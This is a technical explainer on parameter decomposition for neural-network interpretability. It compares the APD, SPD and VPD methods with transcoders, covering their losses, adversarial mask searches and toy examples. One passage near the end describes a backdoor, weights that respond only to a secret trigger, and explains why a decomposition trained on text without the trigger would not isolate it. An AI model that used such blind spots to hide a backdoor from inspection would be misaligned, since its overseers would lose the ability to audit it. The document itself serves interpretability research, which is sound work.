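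But these parts are only a lookup table of the training texts. You could build them without looking inside the network, and they would be useless on a new text. The 2025 paper has an earlier version of this argument, with sets of weights invented for particular tasks instead of single texts.

Even for a network with one weight, a faulty decomposition can pass a test that tries only the needed parts alone and all the parts together. Suppose the network is y = 2x and its inputs are 1 and 3. Let P₁ = 2 be the part for the input 1, P₂ = 2 the part for the input 3, and P₃ = −2 a part that neither input needs. The parts add up to the original weight, 2. For the input 1, P₁ alone gives the correct output of 2, and so do all three parts together. But P₁ and P₂ without P₃ give 4, and P₁ with half of P₂ gives 3, so testing other combinations exposes the fault.

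P₁ and P₂ are copies of one weight for different inputs, so this is also a case of feature splitting. Nothing prevents a transcoder from splitting features this way, even when a layer is just a linear map. The one-weight example shows that requiring the parts to sum to the original weights isn't enough to prevent it either, since a part like P₃ can cancel the excess. Braun and colleagues had argued in 2025 that parameter decomposition avoids splitting because extra parts would stop the sum from matching. The copies are ruled out only if you require that parts can be removed in any combination, which is the argument the VPD paper relies on.

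The stricter test also catches parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output by 5. VPD would therefore count both as needed.

A decomposition that passes this test has a practical benefit, because explanations of single inputs can be combined. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of parts needed for the inputs x₁ and x₂. Restoring the parts in S₂ mustn't disturb the output for x₁:

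$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} P_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} P_i\Big)$$

The same must hold for x₂. A researcher could then explain a whole behaviour by combining explanations of single texts. Removing parts used only in texts about biology should also leave the model behaving normally on all other texts.

### APD: scoring parts by gradient

Testing every combination of removals would take far too long, so each method needs a shortcut. APD uses gradients. Every part is as large as the whole network, and APD begins each training step by running the original network and giving each part a score:

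$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum estimates how much output o would change if you removed part c. The rest of the formula squares this effect, so that positive and negative changes don't cancel, and averages it over the d outputs. APD then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. In the harder toy models, Braun and colleagues also trained these parts to match some of the original network's hidden activations, because a different computation can give the same output.

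Two other losses keep the sum of the parts close to the original weights and make the active parts simple. The simplicity loss raises each singular value of each active part's matrices to a power below 1, then adds up the results. This sum is roughly the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank.

APD found the directions of the toy model's five columns almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but their lengths were only about 89% of the correct values. SAEs cause a similar shrinkage. A harder test used a network that computes xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. APD found a part for each of the 100 functions. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the parts but kept those for the inputs that were present, the output usually changed little. The exceptions came from parts that also helped compute a second function.

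Three problems kept APD from being used on larger networks. It uses a lot of memory, because each part takes as much as the network itself. It also needs a value for k, the average number of parts in use on an input. Sharkey told Filan that the team had searched for the k that gave the known answer, which you can't do for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, add that APD worked only within a very narrow range of settings.

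The third problem is that the gradient is only reliable for small changes, and removing a part is a large change. Suppose an attention head is choosing between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. The first token gets 99.995% of the attention. Based on the gradient, we would expect reducing its score to 0 to lower this by about 0.05 percentage points, but it would actually fall to 50%. APD could therefore leave out a part that the network needs.

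Local loss landscape decomposition, a related method from Chrisman and colleagues (2025), also depends on gradients. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it takes the gradient of a loss that compares the network's output with a baseline output. It then looks for low-rank parts of the weights, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct the gradient for each input. SPD and VPD instead remove parts and measure the effect.

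### SPD: learned scores and random masks

SPD replaces APD's full-size parts with subcomponents, each of which belongs to one weight matrix and has rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

In a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a full-size part has 2.4 million numbers, while a subcomponent has only 3,840. Because subcomponents are simple from the start, SPD can drop the simplicity loss, which had contributed to the shrinkage.

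It also replaces the gradient score with a learned one called causal importance, g, which runs from 0 to 1. A very small network for each subcomponent predicts the score from how well the incoming activations match the direction the subcomponent reads. On a given input, a score of 1 means the model needs the full subcomponent, and 0 means you can shrink it by any amount or remove it.

SPD tests these predictions during training. It draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

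$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

An importance of 1 gives a mask of 1, while an importance of 0.4 gives a mask between 0.4 and 1. SPD then runs the network with the masked matrices and compares its output with the original network's. It repeats the comparison while masking only one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal.

A penalty on the importance scores pushes them down. If the score of a necessary subcomponent falls too low, the random masks shrink the subcomponent, the output gets worse, and training raises the score again. Because the masks change at every step, training samples many combinations of removals. SPD also doesn't require choosing k. It still requires choosing the strength of the importance penalty, but Bushnaq and colleagues found this much easier to set.

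In the five-feature model, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the columns of W, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and 99% of the correct length, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. A second version of the model had a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between compression and recovery. SPD found the same five columns and two more subcomponents that together made up the identity matrix. Almost every input needs both, and dividing the matrix further would have gained nothing. APD failed on this version.

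APD and SPD disagreed on the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Both found one part per function in the matrix that feeds the neurons. In the matrix that reads from the neurons, APD found about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were used together on every input, effectively forming a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD's k was badly chosen. However, they say they were originally unsure of the right answer for this matrix, so the result doesn't test either method against a known solution. SPD also gave roughly one subcomponent per function when they set the importance penalty too high, but its output was much less accurate.

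SPD gave similar results when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, but these results varied with the random seed.

### VPD: searching for the worst masks

The toy models were small enough for random masks to work well. In larger models, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for harmful masks and found some that made the output worse than random guessing, even though the average random mask did little harm.

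For example, suppose 50 unneeded subcomponents each add 0.1 to some number inside the model and 50 others each subtract 0.1. Keeping or removing all 100 leaves the number unchanged, and random masks typically shift it by about 0.3. But keeping the 50 that add and removing the 50 that subtract shifts it by 5.

VPD therefore looks for damaging masks throughout training. It also keeps track of whatever the subcomponents fail to capture in each weight matrix l:

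$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c \mathbf{u}^l_c(\mathbf{v}^l_c)^{\top}$$

With this remainder included, the parts always add up exactly to the original. VPD fixes the remainder's importance at 0, so the model has to work whether the remainder is present or not. At each token, the masked matrix is

$$W'^{\,l} = m^l_{\Delta}\,\Delta^l + \sum_c m^l_c\,\mathbf{u}^l_c(\mathbf{v}^l_c)^{\top}$$

with the same formula for the masks as in SPD. Each training step then goes as follows:

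1. Run the original model on a batch of text, recording its output and the activations that enter each matrix.
2. Give these activations to the importance network, which predicts a score for every subcomponent at every token.
3. Draw random masks within the range that the scores allow, run the masked model, and compare its output with the original.
4. Search the same range for masks that do as much damage as possible, and make the same comparison.
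5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the total loss.

The importance network is now one large transformer that receives activations from every layer and every token, including later tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues used one with eight layers and a width of 2,048 to decompose their four-layer language model of width 768. If the masks simply equalled the scores, such a network could get the right output just by choosing a convenient pattern of subcomponents to switch on and off. Random and damaging masks make this much harder, because they can switch any low-scoring subcomponent back on.

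### The five losses

Two of the losses compare outputs. Let **y**_b be the original model's output on text b, **y**′_b(r) the masked model's output, D the KL divergence between them, and B the number of texts in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{random}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b D\big(\mathbf{y}_b,\mathbf{y}'_b(r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adversarial}} = \max_r \frac{1}{B}\sum_b D\big(\mathbf{y}_b,\mathbf{y}'_b(r)\big)$$

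For the random loss, VPD draws each r uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For the adversarial loss, it approximates the maximum by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving each r in the direction that increases the loss while keeping it between 0 and 1. For both losses, it masks randomly selected matrices and leaves the others unchanged.

The next two losses use the sum of a subcomponent's importance scores over all T tokens of all B texts, with each score raised to a power p:

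$$s^l_c = \sum_{b,t}\big(g^l_{b,t,c}\big)^p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{importance}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c}s^l_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{frequency}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c}s^l_c\log_2\big(1+s^l_c\big)$$

The last loss is the average squared entry of the remainder, over all N weights in the matrices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{remainder}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{ij}\big)^2$$

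The total is a weighted sum of the five:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{remainder}}$$

Bushnaq and colleagues set β₁ and β₂ to 0.5, β₃ to 0.0002, β₄ to 0.0001 and β₅ to 10 million. β₅ is so large because the squared entries are tiny. The remainder needs its own loss because it can have a high rank, so a complicated computation could otherwise go unnoticed there.

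The importance loss reduces the number of subcomponents used on each token. It raises each subcomponent's score to a power p, which falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, a score of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the loss, so training can adjust small scores freely. At p = 0.4, the same score adds 0.16, which creates pressure to reduce it all the way to zero.

The frequency loss is there because a matrix of rank one can still do two unrelated jobs. When Elhage and colleagues' network stored four features as two opposite pairs, one feature in a pair had the direction **w** and the other had −**w**. The two columns combine into a single matrix of rank one:

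$$\mathbf{w}\mathbf{e}_1^{\top} - \mathbf{w}\mathbf{e}_2^{\top} = \mathbf{w}(\mathbf{e}_1-\mathbf{e}_2)^{\top}$$

Here **e**₁ and **e**₂ are the input directions of the two features. Suppose each feature is present on four tokens of a batch, and the two never share a token. The importance scores add up to 8 whether one subcomponent handles both features or each has its own. The frequency loss is lower for separate subcomponents, at 2 × 4 log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 compared with 8 log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4, before dividing by BT.

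Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss after seeing signs of such double use in real decompositions. A description-length argument roughly justifies the logarithm, since a subcomponent that matters on more tokens needs more precise values to keep the total error down. They chose the exact form largely by trial and error and don't claim it is the best.

### How hard should the search be?

A search with no limits would reject decompositions that seem correct. The 100 subcomponents that each shift a number by 0.1 could be real circuits in superposition that are inactive on this text. Their interference normally cancels, and only a mask chosen for this text would make it add up. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count all 100 as needed just because such a mask exists.

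They therefore search for masks that do damage on many texts. During training, the values of r carry over from one batch to the next, with about three updates per batch, so the search can't adapt fully to any one text. When they evaluate a finished decomposition, they start a new search for each batch and apply the same values of r to every text in it.

They don't know how much robustness to require, and a search with many more steps still breaks their published decomposition. They suggest considering which removals a researcher would realistically want to make. Someone removing knowledge of biology from a model, for example, would be very unlikely to happen to choose the one combination that exploits the noise on an unrelated text.

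VPD also takes some tuning, especially of the strength of the importance loss, the learning rate and the step size of the search. The masked model's output is poor if the importance loss is too strong, and too many subcomponents are in use at once if it is too weak. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their language model, but not to the vocabulary matrices. They provided 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use.

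### Squares, curves and coloured shapes

We can also predict from the losses how VPD should treat the invented examples in which SAEs go wrong. In the three-neuron squaring network, the output weights (1, 2, 2) form a matrix of rank one. One subcomponent that reads this direction is enough for every input, whereas one per neuron would mean using three when x is 3. The penalties therefore favour the correct direction, and the by-products don't get subcomponents of their own.

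If a layer rotates a curve that lies in a plane, the rotation takes two subcomponents, and nearly every point on the curve needs both. Using a separate subcomponent for each short segment would fail as P₁ and P₂ did in the one-weight network, because restoring the subcomponents for other segments would distort the output.

Suppose a matrix has a separate output direction for each of red, blue, square and circle. SAEs tend to learn one latent per combination of colour and shape, but a subcomponent can't respond only to red squares. It reads a single direction, so its responses to a red square and a blue circle always have the same sum as its responses to a red circle and a blue square. If three of these responses are zero, the fourth must be zero too.

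This rules out the SAE's solution but doesn't guarantee one subcomponent per property. If every object has exactly one colour and one shape, VPD could treat "square" as the default. The subcomponents for red and blue would each write the output for "square" as well as their own, and a third subcomponent would replace "square" with "circle" when necessary. A fourth would make the sum match the original weights, but no object would need it. Squares would then need one subcomponent and circles two, so if all four objects were equally common, the average would be 1.5 instead of 2, and the penalties would favour this arrangement. It would stop working if some inputs had a colour but no shape, so more varied data would fix the problem, as with Filan's car.

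### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism may need more than one subcomponent, like the two that make up the identity matrix, and it may extend over several weight matrices. SPD's toy models were simple enough for researchers to see which subcomponents belonged together. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues added a clustering step after training that looks for the grouping with the lowest cost:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{grouping}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\,r_i\big)$$

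Here k is the number of groups, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in group i, and sᵢ is now the number of tokens on which at least one of those subcomponents is important. Naming a group takes log₂ k bits each time it is used, and α sets how much each of its subcomponents adds to the description length.

For example, take two subcomponents that are each important on 100 tokens, with about 1,024 groups in total and α equal to 1. In separate groups, their description length is 2 × 100 × (10 + 1) = 2,200. If they are always important together, merging them reduces this to 100 × (10 + 2) = 1,200. If they are never important together, the merged group is used on 200 tokens, which increases the description length to 200 × (10 + 2) = 2,400. Merging shortens the description if they share about 17 or more of their 100 tokens.

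The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks at random from the few merges that give the lowest objective, which helps it avoid getting stuck in a poor grouping. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the objective.

The clustering algorithm counts subcomponents as working together only if they are important on the same token. Attention often uses a query at one token and a key at another, so the algorithm can fail to group two subcomponents that work together across tokens. Clustering after training also makes the earlier tests stricter than necessary, because the masks can remove one member of a group and keep another. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, since they could usually interpret the subcomponents one at a time.

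## Do a network's weights really divide into such parts?

VPD will produce a list of parts for any network, even one whose weights don't naturally divide into mechanisms. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. They concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### Do the parts add up?

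Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. A modest assumption is that every combination of them has some setting of the weights that runs those mechanisms and no others. A stronger assumption is that these settings are sums of fixed parts:

$$\theta_{ABC} = \theta_{AB} + \theta_C = \theta_A + \theta_B + \theta_C$$

Parameter decomposition needs the stronger assumption. With 20 mechanisms, the modest assumption allows about a million unrelated settings, while the stronger one requires every setting to be a combination of the same 20 parts.

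The two assumptions come apart even in a small network:

$$y = s\,(a\,x_A + b\,x_B + c\,x_C), \qquad a = b = c = 1, \quad s = 2$$

The weights (a, b, c, s) are (1, 0, 0, 2) for running mechanism A alone, (0, 1, 0, 2) for B and (0, 0, 1, 2) for C. Every combination of mechanisms has a setting that works, but adding the three single settings gives (1, 1, 1, 6), because each includes its own copy of s. Making s a fourth part that every input needs fixes this, but the fix would fail if the right value of s depended on which mechanisms were left.

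Features can also outnumber the parts, so a list of a network's weight parts is not always a list of its features. Suppose a layer stores three features in a plane, along directions **v**₁, **v**₂ and **v**₃ that are 120 degrees apart, and the next matrix multiplies everything by 5. If each feature gets its own part, 5**v**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ, the parts add up to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5 instead. Shrinking the parts by a third corrects the sum, but then feature 1's own part multiplies **v**₁ by only 3.33, and the other two parts have to supply the rest. Since **v**₁ = −(**v**₂ + **v**₃), any matrix that multiplies **v**₂ and **v**₃ by 5 does the same to **v**₁, so no choice of parts lets you remove feature 1 alone. The matrix is best seen as a single mechanism of rank two, like the identity matrix that SPD split into two subcomponents.

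Nonlinear functions raise a harder problem. If a neuron computes ReLU(x_A + x_B − 1), an input x_A of 0.5 produces 0.5 when x_B is 1 and 0 when x_B is 0, so removing B's weights changes how the neuron responds to A. The best reply is that B counts as needed on that input, and that additivity only has to hold for mechanisms that are not in use. Theorists have designed networks by hand in which many circuits share neurons, interfere only slightly, and have weights that add up to the network's weights. These designs show that additivity is compatible with superposition, but they don't show that training produces such networks.

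Trained networks provide little evidence that weights divide into such parts. In the model that stores five features in two dimensions, each entry of the matrix belongs to exactly one part, so the parts add up trivially. The network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons is weak evidence that trained circuits in superposition add up, although it looked like a better test because its neurons had to be shared. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes its surprisingly good performance to a set-up that accidentally mixed the inputs into the answers the network was trained to give. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

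Additivity may also hold for some matrices and not others. One expectation is that the matrix feeding a layer's neurons is a sum of separate circuits, but the matrix reading from them is not, because a separate read-out for each circuit would be very noisy. Applying SPD to the 100-function network gave separate parts in the first matrix and a single block in the second, which fits this expectation.

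Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary study of how subcomponents interact at the MLP neurons of the four-layer language model. The interactions seemed simpler than in the worst case. The researchers suspect that training causes this, since it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if they all interact, but they call the evidence far from definitive.

### Does the loss choose the parts?

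Even if a set of parts sums to the network's weights, the network may not use those parts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses. They also show that a transcoder for a single matrix can be written as a parameter decomposition. Each latent becomes a part that reads the latent's encoder direction, writes its decoder direction, and is switched on when the latent is active.

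A comparison by Guy Dar, in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, makes the form look even less special. A SwiGLU layer, the gated MLP common in current models, can be written as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i g_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{p}_i, \qquad g_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

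Setting every g to 1 gives a bilinear layer. So the SwiGLU layer already looks like an SPD decomposition of that bilinear layer, with one part per neuron, a score between 0 and 1 for each part, and parts that add up exactly. Dar proposes training a decomposition that starts from the existing neurons, and stresses that none of the post's claims have been tested. But the algebra doesn't depend on those tests, and it shows that ordinary neurons can satisfy the sum requirement even when no one has looked for mechanisms.

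Dar adds that the sum requirement may be weak on its own, and that whether it holds depends on how you write the weights. For example, an attention head's value and output matrices affect the result only through their product. If each matrix is a sum of 10 parts, their product expands into 100 terms, one for each pair of parts. If you decompose the product directly, the parts you get need not match any of those terms.

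The SwiGLU neurons fail the removal test. If **v**ᵢ · **x** is −1, the score is 0.27, and a mask may take any value from 0.27 to 1. Raising the mask from 0.27 to 1 makes the neuron's contribution almost four times as large.

The case for parameter decomposition therefore depends mainly on the removal losses, and Cao and colleagues tested their effect. They trained their transcoder variant on one matrix from each of three models, adding either a loss for matching the original weights or a loss for random removals. They then gave a language model four texts on which one part was active and one text from another part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

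| Version of the transcoder | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| With the sum loss | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| With the removal loss | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Dropping the same losses from a modified VPD had mixed effects. Without the removal loss, for example, the interpretability score fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 but rose slightly on the two larger models. The results show that the losses strongly affect which parts come out. They don't show that the parts found without the losses are closer to the model's own, because interpretability scores can be high even for a model with random weights. Cao and colleagues still think the removal loss encourages useful properties, but say it is unclear whether independently removable parts can be obtained.

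Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition assumes less than its rivals. This is their best answer to the objection that the parts are artifacts of the loss. A transcoder replaces a layer with a wider one that can carry out computations the original could not. Any combination of weight parts is a setting of the original network's weights, so the decomposition can't introduce a new kind of computation. This limits what can be an artifact, but the same weights can be divided in many ways, and the loss still determines which division results.

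Some parts were products of the training procedure. When the importance penalty was too strong, SPD split mechanisms into too many subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this splitting largely disappeared when they stopped masks from falling slightly below zero. If a mechanism has rank two or more, its individual subcomponents are arbitrary, because only their sum matters. The directions that query and key matrices write can also drift, rotating together so that they still match each other.

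The penalty on the number of parts can also make a decomposition miss mechanisms that the network has. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, tested this with a version of VPD that decomposes only what a chosen set of inputs uses. They trained a small network to repeat a number from 1 to 15, and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training so that each layer learned to do the task alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. Once one copy has produced a confident answer, adding or removing the other hardly changes the output, so the other copy passes the removal test and leaving it out lowers the penalty.

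Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed the parts of a language model that handle CSS, the code that sets the style of web pages. They saw no such signs for two memorised Python phrases. If a decomposition misses a copy, someone who uses it to delete a fact could leave a working duplicate behind.

### Why low rank doesn't mean simple

A rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, as the example of two opposite features showed. It can also do more than two, because any number of circuits that write the same direction **u** have weights that add up to a rank-one matrix:

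$$\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}_1^{\top} + \mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}_2^{\top} + \dots + \mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}_8^{\top} = \mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{v}_1 + \mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{v}_8)^{\top}$$

The same happens when circuits read one shared direction and write different ones. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example based on *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which describes a hand-designed network that runs exactly one of its circuits at a time without error. In their version, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers 21 neurons wide. The circuits form groups of eight that share source or target neurons, so the weights of each group add up to a rank-one matrix. VPD could therefore return eight subcomponents, each mixing eight unrelated circuits, instead of one per circuit.

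Suppose each circuit is in use on 100 tokens of a batch. As with the two opposite features, the importance scores have the same total either way, here 6,400, but the frequency loss favours separate subcomponents:

$$64 \times 100 \times \log_2 101 \approx 42{,}600, \qquad 8 \times 800 \times \log_2 801 \approx 61{,}700$$

The separate circuits are cheaper, by about 3 bits per token.

The same arithmetic can split a mechanism that you would want to keep whole. Suppose a layer writes "this is a digit" in response to any of ten digit tokens, whose vectors are at right angles. Its weights have the same form as those of ten unrelated circuits that write one direction, so the losses can't distinguish the two. Ten subcomponents, one per digit, would have a lower frequency loss than a single one for all digits. They would also pass the removal test, since restoring the subcomponent for 7 does nothing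 on a 3. The clustering step wouldn't combine them, because it groups subcomponents that are important on the same tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the limit on rank and the frequency loss as stand-ins for a measure of simplicity that nobody has yet found, and they expect that rank may fail in other ways too. They also note that a short description of the weights in use isn't the same as a short description of the computation. For example, two subcomponents that interact through a neuron's nonlinear function are harder to explain than two that don't, but VPD penalizes both pairs equally.

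### How much robustness is enough?

Parameter decomposition needs a removal test to rule out lookup tables, but an unlimited search would also reject decompositions that look correct. It could exploit interference, as in the earlier example of 100 unneeded subcomponents, half of which raise a number by 0.1 while the other half lower it. For N such subcomponents with effects of size ε, the typical shift under random masks and the largest possible shift are

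$$\varepsilon\sqrt{N/12} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon N/2$$

With N subcomponents, the worst-case shift is √(3N) times the typical shift from random masks, or about 17 times for 100 subcomponents and 173 times for 10,000. Even if the effects shrink as the network grows, so that random masks always shift the number by about 0.3, the worst-case shift rises from 5 to 50. It is therefore less reasonable to demand complete robustness in larger networks.

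Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a circuit that can change the output isn't really unused. They say such circuits are somewhat involved, so a description without them is mostly faithful rather than completely so. Leaving them out makes the description far shorter and reduces accuracy only in extremely rare cases, when someone removes a very particular set of parts on a very particular text.

That still doesn't settle how much robustness to require. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest considering the removals that a researcher might actually make, so the answer depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to combine explanations of single texts needs the output to stay intact when parts used on other texts are restored, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose directing the search towards these combinations. Someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology needs robustness to deleting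 the parts involved, including combinations of parts that are never used together on one text.

Some of the difficulty comes from treating parts as either needed or not, when their effects on the output vary continuously. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training the importance network to predict a sliding cut-off instead. A researcher could then choose a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one from the same decomposition, but would still have to decide how much error to accept.

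### What the sample of text leaves open

VPD learns which parts matter by running the model on text, so its results depend on that text even though the parts are made of weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested a very narrow sample by running SPD on the model that stores five features in two dimensions, with only feature 2 ever present. SPD recovered the correct weights for that feature. In the parts it found, the weights for the other four features could take any values because they only ever multiplied zeros. SPD also produced many parts that were never used but had nonzero weights for the other features.

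The same thing happened in a 12-layer language model, which they decomposed using only two Python prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The parts reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model on other text. The activations from two short prompts cover only a small part of activation space, and nothing constrained what the parts did elsewhere.

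The targeted method solves this by adding ordinary text. On the two prompts, the subcomponents have to produce the output while the search can remove the remainder, which is the part of the original weights that the subcomponents leave out. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on, and any use of the subcomponents still adds to the importance loss. This moves everything that isn't used on the prompts into the remainder and makes the subcomponents less likely to respond to unrelated text. Removing the subcomponents specific to the two completions then erased those completions and barely changed the model's behaviour on other text.

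Even with the extra text, the parts depend on the target sample. When the target was feature 2 alone, the method found only one of the identity matrix's two dimensions, the one along that feature's direction. It recovered the whole matrix when the target included features 1, 2 and 3. In the four-layer language model, decomposing the two Python prompts gave 77 subcomponents, although the same prompts use 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition. One reason is that two subcomponents can merge into one if they are always active together at constant strengths. Vigouroux and Sharkey conclude that researchers have to choose text that separates the mechanisms they care about.

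A defender can argue that data should help determine the parts, because the weights alone allow too many decompositions and a mechanism is worth naming only if some input uses it. Broad text also constrains the parts far better than two prompts do. But no sample covers every input, and the missing inputs may be the ones a researcher most needs to understand. The backdoor described earlier adds 5**uv**ᵀ to a matrix and responds only to a secret trigger. If the text never contains the trigger, **v** · **a** is always zero, and removing those weights never changes the output on that text. The parts must add up to the original matrix, so 5**uv**ᵀ has to appear somewhere, either in the remainder or spread over subcomponents. But nothing in training would gather it into one part or train the importance network to predict when it matters.

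## Is parameter decomposition more faithful than methods based on activations?

Researchers can compare the parts that VPD finds with transcoder latents from the same model, whether or not the network's weights divide into mechanisms. Braun and colleagues made the main comparison in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD paper, where they trained several kinds of transcoder on the four-layer language model they had decomposed with VPD.

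### How much of the model do the parts reproduce?

By the end of training, 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents were still live, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. An average token uses 205 of them, about 8.5 for each of the 24 decomposed matrices. That is a large simplification, since each matrix can write in up to 768 independent directions. Even if all 205 were in the MLPs, where subcomponents are largest, they would contain about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million in these matrices. The second layer has 848 live subcomponents and uses 19 per token, while the last has 3,472 and uses 92.

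The table shows the model's cross-entropy loss when Braun and colleagues kept different sets of subcomponents. In every row except the first, they left out the remainder (the part of each matrix that the subcomponents don't capture). The last column shows what percentage of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
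| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents together nearly equal the original weights, so the loss of 2.72 is expected. The row for importance above 0 is more informative because it includes only the subcomponents VPD marks as needed. There the loss rises by 0.23, to a level the original model passed after 12% of its training. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small rise can return it to its level from much earlier.

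Random masks do better than keeping only the needed subcomponents. These masks leave the other subcomponents on at half strength on average, so the others must still contribute a little. Braun and colleagues could have closed most of this gap by adding a loss for the needed subcomponents alone, but a decomposition can do well on such a loss without capturing any more of the model's computation.

For comparison, a top-k SAE with 16 million latents recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers about as much while replacing every layer. But the two models differ greatly in size, and the measure also depends on how efficiently their developers trained them, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that VPD is more faithful.

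### Searching for harmful removals

VPD's stricter standard of faithfulness is that you can remove the unneeded subcomponents in any combination. Braun and colleagues tested this by searching for the most damaging masks on a batch of 128 texts. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions after searches of different lengths.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
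| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks give about 0.24. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability could score at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. The longest searches therefore do far worse than uniform guessing, because the masked model gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model.

Complete robustness was never the aim, but Braun and colleagues think much more is achievable than the present level, and they don't know whether that level is enough for combining explanations of single texts. You would learn little from the same test on a transcoder, because its inactive latents have strength zero, so removing them changes nothing.

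### The comparison with transcoders

Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with the subcomponents that VPD marks as needed, and measured the rise in loss. They trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output.

Active parts are hard to count fairly because VPD uses two matrices per MLP, a cross-layer latent writes to several layers, and a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has more parameters than an ordinary transcoder latent. Braun and colleagues therefore counted in three ways: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total parameters in use. VPD had the smaller rise in loss for a given L0 on all three.

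This comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained on the model's final output, which is also what the test measures. So Braun and colleagues also trained transcoders end to end in three modes, using the same KL divergence loss as VPD. In the first, each transcoder receives clean inputs from a run of the original model. In the second, it receives inputs produced by the earlier transcoders, including their errors. In the third, only one MLP is replaced at a time. The table shows the rise in loss for ordinary transcoders and VPD.

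| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors passed on |
| Transcoders, errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 in all three modes |

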